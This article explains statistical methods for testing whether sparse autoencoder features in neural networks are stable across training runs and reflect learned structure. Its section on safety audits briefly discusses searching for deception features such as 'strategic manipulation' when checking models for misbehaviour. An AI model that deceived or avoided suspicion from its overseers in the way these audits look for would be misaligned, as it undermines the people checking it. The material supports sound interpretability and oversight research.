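# Statistical Tests for Whether Interpretability Features Are Stable and Genuine

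## What counts as a stable feature and what counts as a genuine one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Much of this research involves looking for features, which are patterns in a network's internal numbers that match something a person can name, such as a percent sign, a legal citation, or a refusal. Researchers who want many features often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the larger network's internal numbers from a few active elements of a large dictionary. One SAE can return tens of thousands of features.

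The features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find may not be facts about the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting weights, and only 30% of the features appeared in both. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and in many settings got features that scored about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature is not stable if it does not reappear in a second run, and not genuine if it does not depend on what the network learned. Stability and genuineness need separate tests because a feature can have either one without the other.

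### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Vision models work the same way with image patches instead of tokens, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to their activations. Activations contain a lot of information about the model's computation, but people can't understand the raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

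Reading one number at a time does not help much, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation $h$ accordingly as

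$$h = \sum_{j} a_j f_j ,$$

where the $f_j$ are the directions and the $a_j$ are nonnegative amounts, nearly all of them zero. An SAE is an attempt to recover the $f_j$ from a large pile of activations. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per feature and many more entries than the model has dimensions (Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many, which gives 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B). Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and the feature adds a multiple of it to the reconstruction $\hat h$ when active. The function $\sigma$ makes $z$ sparse. In older designs it is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With four features and $k=2$, encoder outputs of (0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4) become (0,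 3.1, 0, 1.4), and the reconstruction is 3.1 times the second decoder direction plus 1.4 times the fourth, plus the bias.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes dense codes, usually through the sum of the entries of $z$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because its sparsity step already limits the number of active features. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average activation.

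This loss doesn't measure meaning or what the network later does with the activation. A low loss also doesn't show that the dictionary is the right one. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, some common and most rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reached an explained variance of about 71%, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions.

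Clustering is a cruder way to get features. In k-means, the most familiar version, the researcher picks a number of clusters, places that many centers at random, assigns every activation to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The feature is the cluster, or the direction of its center. Each activation belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas an SAE can have dozens of features active at once. The result can depend on the random starting centers and the choice of distance measure. If the researcher sets the number of clusters to twenty, k-means returns twenty even when the data has no distinct clusters.

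Probing starts from the other end, with a property the researcher already has in mind. Given activations from film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", one fits a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{positive}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

and the weight vector $w$ is the feature. The fit has essentially one best solution for a given set of examples, so the seed hardly matters here; the choice of examples does. The larger worry with probes is what a good one proves. High accuracy on new reviews shows that the activation contains the information, which is weaker than showing that the network computes it or uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes the slide from one claim to the other as a failure in its own right, separate from any noise in the measurement.

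Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that SAEs and probes need a dictionary or labeled examples, while a network's neurons need neither. A neuron therefore does not depend on an extraction seed, though retraining the network from scratch could still change it.

### What a test can vary

"The feature recurs" is an incomplete sentence until someone says what changed between the runs.

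| Source of variation | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| SAE seed | The SAE's starting weights | Network, activations, settings |
| Activation sample | The texts or images behind the activations | Network, settings |
| Dictionary size and sparsity | The number of features; $k$ or $\alpha$ | Network, activations |
| Layer | The depth at which the researcher reads activations | Network, input texts |
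| The network's training seed | The network's own starting weights | Architecture, training data |
| Model size or family | The whole network | At most the input texts |

The first three rows test the extraction method, since the network never changes. The fifth and sixth test whether other networks learn the same thing, and a feature could fail those tests and still describe the network under study well. The sources also interact. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds depends on dictionary size, $k$, layer and length of training, so a seed-stability figure holds for the settings that produced it.

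### Stable, genuine, both, neither

A feature is stable if it recurs when a specified source of variation changes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measure this for each feature. They train many SAEs that differ only in seed, take a feature from one, and count how many of the others contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one). The share of SAEs with a match estimates the feature's reappearance probability. Their main experiment has 96 SAEs, so a feature with a match in 60 of the other 95 scores 0.63. They call a feature stable if it scores 0.95 or above and unstable if it scores 0.05 or below.

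A feature is genuine if it reflects structure that the trained network learned. Researchers can gather evidence for this in two ways. They can compare the feature with what the same method finds in a null model, a version of the network or data that lacks the structure, such as the same architecture with random weights. They can also remove or amplify the feature and see whether the network's output changes.

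The stable features in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, come close to being genuine as well. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction, fed the result back into the network and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Deleting stable features worsened predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. This is evidence that the stable features affect the model's output, but only comparison with a null model could show that training produced them.

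Stable artifacts are easy to produce by accident. Researchers had matched features between neighboring layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, with good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the agreement likely depends on this. In a more extreme case, Korznikov and colleagues use a baseline SAE whose decoder directions stay frozen at their random starting values. If this SAE is trained twice from the same seed on different texts, every direction recurs with a cosine of exactly 1, even though training never changed any of them. Varying the seed exposes this artifact, but not every artifact depends on the seed. For example, a feature that fires on a single word can appear even when the SAE is trained on a random network, because the input already contains the word's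 identity, and an SAE trained with another seed would probably learn it too.

Features can also be genuine but unstable. Suppose one run returns three perpendicular directions, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and another returns a different perpendicular set, (⅔,⅔,−⅓), (−⅓,⅔,⅔) and (⅔,−⅓,⅔). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 no feature has a match, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues created this situation using synthetic data whose true features they knew. Their SAEs recovered the subspace reliably, while the individual features differed from seed to seed. They found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features together occupy subspaces that recur. Individually, those features have little effect on the network, so the structure may be real but unimportant.

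Features that are neither stable nor genuine are ordinary noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity. The paper's own version uses BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. Some of the main axes of variation in the model's activations correlate with whether a film review is positive, but a different handful would correlate with new random weights.

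Stability and genuineness correspond to the much older concepts of reliability and validity in measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is reliable but not valid. However, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, use "reliability" for closeness to the ground truth, and treat stability as a prerequisite for it.

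Classical test theory expresses this prerequisite as a bound. A test's correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 caps the correlation at 0.7. For network features, the cap applies to whichever unit is measured, such as a direction or a subspace. In the three-dimensional example, the single directions are very unreliable but the subspace is perfectly reliable, so the remedy is to measure the subspace instead.

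Stability is only partial evidence that a feature is genuine. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a feature which keeps emerging across runs is more likely to be a stable abstraction learned from the data distribution than an artifact of one run. Recurrence across seeds does rule out accidents of initialization, but an SAE trained on a random network also learns from the data distribution, so recurrence doesn't show that the network itself learned anything.

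### What a safety audit assumes

AI companies now use features when they check a model before release. Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the company's methods for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples of features with names like "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a further shift at Anthropic toward present-day safety work, including investigating why a model misbehaved.

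An audit that names a feature assumes that another run would find it, and some conclusions depend on that assumption more than others. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when a sentence announcing harmful intent came first. Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. That effect is a fact about the model, regardless of what a second dictionary would contain. The claim that it involves a single feature is less secure, since another dictionary might spread the same effect over three features.

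Instability between training runs most weakens claims of absence. An auditor who reports that no deception feature was active has searched only one dictionary, which may lack a deception feature that another run would learn. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations that had a good explanation score. Its assigned counterpart in the second run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and fired on something else.

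### The statistical vocabulary

A null hypothesis is the explanation that a test tries to rule out, such as that a probe would do just as well on a random network. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a probe scores 74% on the trained network. The researcher refits it on 99 random versions of the network, and three of them reach 74% or more. Counting the observed result along with the random ones gives p = (3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this procedure and points out that it is valid for any number of random versions, though with 20 the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

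Multiple testing produced the false positives in the salmon study. If none of 16,384 features is genuine, about 819 will still pass a test at the 0.05 level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.000003. Reaching a p-value that small with the counting method above requires at least 327,679 random networks, too many to train SAEs on in practice. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those reported. At an FDR of 5%, a list of 1,000 features would contain about 50 false ones on average.

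The bootstrap uses a single sample to estimate how much a result would vary across samples. Suppose a feature fires on ten texts and seven are about law. The bootstrap draws ten texts from those ten with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the share about law. After a few thousand redraws, the middle 95% of the shares run from 0.4 to 1.0, so the original estimate of 70% is imprecise.

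Subsampling draws smaller sets without replacement. A researcher might recluster 100 random halves of the activations and find that a cluster reappears in 83 of them, a recurrence rate of 0.83. Any two halves share about half their members, so they are not independent, and some of the agreement comes from the shared data.

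## Matching features between runs and the agreement expected by chance

To measure how often a feature recurs, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which features in two runs are the same. The rule can't rely on index numbers, because an SAE's features have no natural order. Shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way doesn't change the function the SAE computes, so two runs that learn identical features will almost certainly list them in different orders. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for percent signs in both of their SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open language model from EleutherAI. It is number 14,931 in one SAE and 5,456 in the other.

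### Two matching rules

Both common rules start from a table with a row for each feature in run A and a column for each feature in run B. Each cell holds the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, a quantity that psychologists know as Tucker's congruence coefficient. Here is an invented example with three features per run:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
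| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Nearest-neighbor matching takes the largest entry in each row. It matches A1 and A2 to B1 and A3 to B3, leaving B2 unmatched, and the average similarity is 0.87. Matching from run B instead pairs B2 with A2 at 0.55 and lowers the average to 0.80, so the average depends on which run comes first.

One-to-one matching gives each feature a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.40. Swapping the partners of A1 and A2 would lower the total to 1.85. With 16,384 features there are too many pairings to check them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed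 and colleagues, 2026, conference version of their position paper) reports that matching 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

At a threshold of 0.7, all three features of run A have a match under nearest-neighbor matching, but only two do under one-to-one matching. Nearest-neighbor matching tests whether run B contains something close to a given feature, while one-to-one matching tests whether the two runs contain the same list of features. One-to-one matching also has to pair the remaining features with each other, so the Supreme Court citation feature was given a partner at a cosine of 0.10. The two rules differ more when the dictionaries differ in size. The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares GPT-2 SAEs with 1,536 and 768 features, and nearest-neighbor matching gives 1,536 scores in one direction and 768 in the other. One-to-one matching would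 leave half of the larger dictionary without partners.

For dictionaries of equal size, the choice of rule hardly matters. Gerasimov and colleagues divided the number of features matched under both rules by the number matched under either, and got 0.978 ± 0.001. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of features have the same best score under both. The case in the table, where two features of one run lie close to a single feature of the other, seems to be uncommon. Lim, Dasari and colleagues found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that near-duplicates within a dictionary were rare at every sparsity level they tried.

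### What each similarity score measures

The simplest summary is the mean maximum cosine similarity, the average of the nearest-neighbor scores:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A,B)=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max_{j}\,\cos(a_i,b_j).$$

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this formula to learned features and a network's known neurons. In a stability test, the second dictionary replaces the neurons. The score depends on which dictionary is matched to which, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions. The averaged score can still count one feature of run B many times.

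Song and colleagues prefer a mean matched correlation, which averages over one-to-one pairs and ignores the sign of each cosine:

$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos(a_i,b_{\pi(i)})\right|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. Ignoring the sign makes sense for principal components, the main axes of variation in a dataset, since either end of an axis can count as positive. It makes less sense for SAEs. An SAE only adds nonnegative amounts of a feature, so two opposite directions push the reconstruction in opposite ways. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) accordingly keeps the sign for SAE features and drops it only for principal components.

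Neither average shows how the individual scores are distributed. A mean of 0.80 could come from pairs that all score 0.80, or from 80% of pairs at 0.97 and the rest at 0.14. Real SAEs look more like the second case, since Paulo and Belrose found one cluster of close pairs and another of nearly unrelated ones. The share of features above 0.7 describes such data better, but the cutoff is a convention. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features that each match a third at 0.7 can be perpendicular to each other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher cutoff lowers the stable share for every type of SAE they tried but doesn't change how the types rank. The share also depends on which features are counted. In their least sparse SAEs, with 256 active features per token, Lim and colleagues counted 3.4% of all features as stable, but about 16% of those that ever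 fired.

Decoder scores also ignore the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder and once on the decoder, and count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* supports this caution. It reports mean maximum decoder cosines of 0.91–0.93 for Pythia-type networks trained from different seeds, but describes a "catastrophic encoder failure" behind those numbers. Even this matching rule compares only weights, but whether a feature fires also depends on its bias and, in a TopK SAE, on how strongly the other features respond.

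A more direct check is to run both SAEs on held-out text, record how strongly each feature fires on every token, and correlate these values between the SAEs. Lim and colleagues did this for SAEs on Pythia-70M. Stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best match, and at most 0.03 with the second-best match, so decoder matching found features that respond to the same tokens in those SAEs. Decoder matching doesn't always work so well. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares five designs on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. With about 32 active features per input, a design called MP-SAE has a decoder score of 0.87 but a correlation of only 0.69. Ranking the designs by correlation instead of decoder score moves it from second place to fourth.

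Correlation has blind spots too. A copy that always fires at half strength correlates perfectly with the original, and a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens gives only about ten events in a million tokens of text. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction, timing and strength in one error. Li subtracts a feature's contribution from every token, does the same for its match in another SAE, and compares what the two subtractions removed. Relative to the size of the first contribution, the squared difference is

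$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two records of activation strengths, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. Identical features have an error of 0, and Li accepts errors up to 0.25. With $c=\rho=0.9$ and equal sizes, the error is already 0.38. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1-c^2\rho^2$, so a pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87 to pass even if both features fire on exactly the same tokens. A pair that just clears the usual 0.7 can never pass.

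Li also ran the rest of the network after each subtraction, on DINOv2 and another vision encoder, SigLIP, and compared the changes in the final output. Across three settings, 12% to 70% of pairs had similar effects on the output. These percentages cover every sampled feature and its assigned partner, however poor the match. Predictions based on the error at the layer were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs, so that error can be used to screen pairs with less compute than running the rest of the network.

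All of these scores compare features one at a time, so they are low for dictionaries that divide the same subspace differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that this can happen even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose all activations lie along one direction $v$. One SAE can reconstruct them from two directions tilted 60 degrees to either side of $v$, since those two add up to exactly $v$. A second SAE can use two directions tilted by the same angle in a perpendicular plane. No cosine between the two dictionaries then exceeds 0.25, and a large enough tilt brings the highest cosine below any positive threshold.

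Principal angles detect the agreement. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $Q_A^{\top}Q_B$. In the tilted example the angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the dictionaries share only $v$.

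Gerasimov and colleagues use a related score, which measures how much of the squared length of one seed's unstable features lies along the main axes of another seed's unstable features. A subspace score can't identify individual features, and it becomes uninformative for large subspaces. A random vector in $d$ dimensions has on average $r/d$ of its squared length in any given $r$-dimensional subspace, so 500 dimensions out of 768 capture 65% by chance. A full dictionary of 16,384 features normally spans all 768 dimensions, so comparing two full dictionaries this way would show perfect agreement regardless of what they had learned.

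### The chance level for random directions

Cosine scores also have a chance level above zero, because each feature is matched to the most similar of thousands of candidates. The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and is approximately normal for large $d$. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact density of the angle $\theta$ between them, which is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$ and concentrates around 90 degrees as $d$ grows.

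The probability that the cosine exceeds a value $t$ is therefore roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. With $F$ random candidates, about $Fe^{-dt^2/2}$ of them exceed $t$, and the best match lies near the point where this number falls to one:

$$Fe^{-dt^2/2}=1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

For the GPT-2 setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, $d=768$ and $F=16{,}384$, so $\ln F=9.70$ and $t=\sqrt{19.4/768}\approx0.16$. This estimate is too high because $e^{-dt^2/2}$ overstates the tail probability. The exact expectation is about 0.14.

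| Dimensions | Features | Rough formula | Closer calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The agreement expected by chance depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary. A mean maximum cosine of 0.34 would show real agreement on GPT-2 but not on a 128-dimensional network with the same number of features. The extreme-value laws of Cai and colleagues concern the closest pair anywhere in a set of vectors, for which the cosine expected by chance is higher, about $\sqrt{4\ln F/d}$, or 0.22 in the GPT-2 setting.

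Chance agreement explains the low cluster in real comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early forum post, found that maximum cosine similarities peaked near 0.3 and 1, and that the low scores followed the distribution for random vectors. The Pythia-160M dictionaries of Song and colleagues have the same dimensions as the GPT-2 ones, and 345 of their 16,383 matched pairs score below 0.195. A language model rated how similar the explanations of matched features were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs scoring below 0.195 averaged about 2, compared with 8.3 for pairs above 0.58.

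A cosine threshold of 0.7 effectively rules out chance matches between random directions. In 768 dimensions, the probability that at least one of 16,384 random candidates matches a given feature that well is below 1 in $10^{100}$. Average cosines do need to be compared with the level expected by chance, which takes almost no computation. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports each mean matched cosine next to the same score for two random dictionaries of the same size.

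### Stricter nulls for crowded activations

Random directions set too low a baseline, because real activations don't fill their space evenly. If a few directions carry most of the variance, two SAEs will both place features near them, and those features will have higher cosines than random vectors even when they have nothing else in common. For unit vectors drawn independently from a distribution with second-moment matrix $\Sigma$, the expected squared cosine is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, which equals $1/d$ in $d$ dimensions only if the vectors spread evenly. If the features occupied just half of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the chance level would rise from 0.14 to 0.20. GPT-2's unstable features are similarly concentrated. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the decoder directions of these features have an effective rank, a count of the dimensions in use, of only 59–65% of 768.

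Lim and colleagues used a null that keeps part of this structure. They multiplied the whole partner dictionary by one random rotation, which preserved every cosine within the partner, including those in tightly packed groups, but removed any correspondence with the first dictionary. No pair exceeded 0.7 after the rotation. To test whether features in dense regions look stable merely because they have many neighbors, they labeled the best-scoring features in the rotated comparison as "stable". Density predicted these labels no better than chance.

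The rotation controls for how close together the features are within each dictionary, but not for both dictionaries having features concentrated in the same part of the space. A randomly rotated direction is just a random direction, so the average chance score is no higher than before. A null that controls for this shared concentration has to keep the concentrated directions where they are.

Li builds a surrogate dataset by drawing artificial tokens from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real ones, then trains SAEs on it. The surrogate keeps the high-variance directions and discards all other structure. On SigLIP, SAEs trained on the surrogate left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained on real tokens, so a good reconstruction needs little more than the covariance. The drawback is that each layer requires training a new set of SAEs.

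A null distribution can also be used to set the threshold for a match. Lim and colleagues found very few matches in their SAEs with 256 active features and suspected that a threshold of 0.7 was too strict for them. They computed each feature's best similarity to a handful of other features chosen at random, and took the 95th percentile of these values as the new threshold. The share of features that matched rose from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%, still far below the 66–84% in SAEs with fewer active features. About 5% of unrelated features pass such a threshold by construction, so a third or more of the 12.6–15% may be chance matches.

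### Reconstruction settles before agreement

In the ICML 2026 abstract *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when the decoder directions of different seeds agreed no better than random ones. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level. The implied chance level of 0.30 matches the value for about 2,000 random directions in 128 dimensions. Liu derives the chance level from the order statistics of random inner products, and the predictions came within 0.03% of simulated baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

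Liu saw the same delay in three Pythia models. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, SAEs of every size from 1.3 to 10 times the activations' effective rank reached 4.3–4.7 times the chance level of agreement with enough training. With less training, SAEs above a certain size relative to the effective rank had looked unstable. These ratios don't compare well across networks. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions and a chance level of at most about 0.12 for these dictionaries, so 4.7 times chance is a cosine of 0.57 or less. That is lower agreement than the 0.73 on the small transformer, even though the ratio is higher.

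Liu also reports a case in which above-chance agreement was misleading. When training restarted features that had stopped firing, agreement between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without restarts. One possible reason for the jump is that training recipes often aim restarted features at poorly reconstructed inputs, and two runs on the same data would pick many of the same inputs. Comparison with a random-dictionary null can't reveal this kind of artifact, but measuring agreement at several points in training can.

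*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reaches the same conclusion with a wider set of checks. In short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the chance level (at most about 0.145 if chance is 0.143). Longer training raised the decoder scores, but agreement in when features fire and what they do lagged behind. The paper recommends reporting four measures together: reconstruction, decoder matching against a null, activation agreement on held-out data, and a test against ground truth or downstream effects.

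These are probably not independent confirmations. A third ICML title, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, has the same abstract as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation*, word for word, and nearly repeats the subtitle of Liu's paper. Liu's abstract has different wording and numbers but reports the same central finding and uses the same kind of null. The three are best read as one line of work, probably by the same author. Anyone can check the simple geometry behind the chance level, but another group still needs to replicate the delay between reconstruction and agreement.

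*Null-Calibrated Evaluation* also treats scores from overlapping pairs of seeds as dependent, which affects error bars throughout this literature. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, which form 36 pairs. Each SAE belongs to eight pairs, so one unusual run shifts eight scores. If differences between runs account for all the variation, a standard error that treats the 36 scores as independent is about three times too small. A simple remedy is to leave out each SAE in turn, along with all its pairs, and measure how much the average changes.

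## Resampling methods from genomics for clusters and components

Matching compares two runs at a time. Genomics researchers developed methods that combine many runs, because their clusters kept changing. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each patient's tumor and group patients with similar profiles, in the hope that each group is a subtype of the disease. With many genes and few patients, the groups can easily reflect noise and fail to reappear in a second set of patients. Results can also differ for the same patients. A much-studied lymphoma dataset has 62 samples from three diagnosed diseases, and separate analyses found two, three or possibly four clusters in it, depending on the method and the choice of genes. Dividing the samples into three clusters using the 200 most variable genes splits one of the diseases in two instead of separating all three.

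### Consensus clustering

Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, reasoned that if patients really fall into distinct groups, another sample of patients should produce much the same groups. Since new patients are hard to come by, they draw many random subsets of the patients they have and cluster each subset into $K$ groups. For every pair of patients $i$ and $j$ they then compute

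$$M(i,j)=\frac{\text{number of subsets in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a cluster}}{\text{number of subsets that contain both}}.$$

Suppose six items, A to F, lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12, and k-means divides them into two clusters. With all six items, the best solution is {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}. Leaving out one item at a time gives six subsets:

| Left out | First cluster | Second cluster |
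|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | E, F |
| B | A, C, D | E, F |
| C | A, B | D, E, F |
| D | A, B, C | E, F |
| E | A, B, C, D | F |
| F | A, B, C | D, E |

Each pair of items appears together in four of the subsets. C and D share a cluster in three of those four, so their entry in the consensus matrix is 0.75:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
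| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher then clusters the items again, using the matrix as the measure of similarity, to get the final groups. D has an average consensus of 0.58 with A, B and C and 0.38 with E and F, so it narrowly joins the first group. Each group's score is the average consensus over all its pairs, which is 0.79 for {A, B, C, D} and 1 for {E, F}. To choose $K$, the researcher repeats the procedure for several values and looks for the matrix whose entries are closest to 0 or 1. Real analyses use far more than six subsets, and Monti and colleagues used 500 in their simulated examples.

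Consensus clustering applies directly to k-means clusters of activations but fits SAE features less well. Two tokens can share three active features and differ in twenty others, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether they belong together.

### Scores for single clusters and for new data

Christian Hennig's 2007 clusterwise method scores each cluster in the full dataset separately. For each resampled dataset, it drops the original cluster's members that the resample left out, then finds the new cluster with the highest Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either cluster. The score is the average of these overlaps across resamples.

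In the example, {A, B, C, D} has a perfect match in four of the six subsets. In the subset without C, the best match for {A, B, D} is {A, B}, an overlap of 2/3, and in the subset without F the overlap is 3/4. The average is 0.90. For {E, F} it is 0.86. According to the documentation of fpc, an R package that includes Hennig's method, a stable cluster should average at least 0.75 and a highly stable one at least 0.85. A cluster between 0.6 and 0.75 may reflect a real pattern with uncertain membership, and one below 0.6 should not be trusted. By this standard both clusters are highly stable, even though D joins the other cluster in two of the five subsets that contain it. The consensus matrix shows an uncertain member more clearly.

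The Jaccard score is easier to apply to SAE features because it doesn't require every token to belong to exactly one group. A researcher can treat the tokens on which a feature fires as its members. If a feature fires on 1,000 tokens and its best match in another run fires on 900, with 800 in common, the Jaccard score is 800/1,100, or 0.73. But the guideline values come from experience with ordinary clusters and may not suit features that fire on one token in 100,000.

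Robert Tibshirani and Guenther Walther proposed prediction strength in 2005, which tests whether clusters predict how new data will group. The researcher splits the data into a training half and a test half, clusters each into $k$ groups, and then assigns the test items to the nearest training centers. For each test cluster, the score is the share of its pairs that the training centers also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest score of any test cluster:

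$$ps(k)=\min_{j}\ \frac{\text{pairs in test cluster } j \text{ that the training centers keep together}}{\text{all pairs in test cluster } j}.$$

If the training centers divide a test cluster of ten items into eight and two, they keep 29 of its 45 pairs together, for a score of 0.64. The usual rule is to choose the largest $k$ that scores at least 0.8 or 0.9. A single cluster always scores 1, so the rule can select $k = 1$, which leaves the data undivided. Taking the minimum across clusters works for a handful of them, but with thousands, one bad cluster would determine the result, so reporting every cluster's score would be more useful.

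### Pooling components from repeated runs

Matrix factorization is closer to SAE training, since it describes each item as a mixture of components instead of assigning it to one group. It also has the same problem with random seeds. Independent component analysis (ICA), for example, usually starts from random values when it searches for directions along which the data vary as independently as possible.

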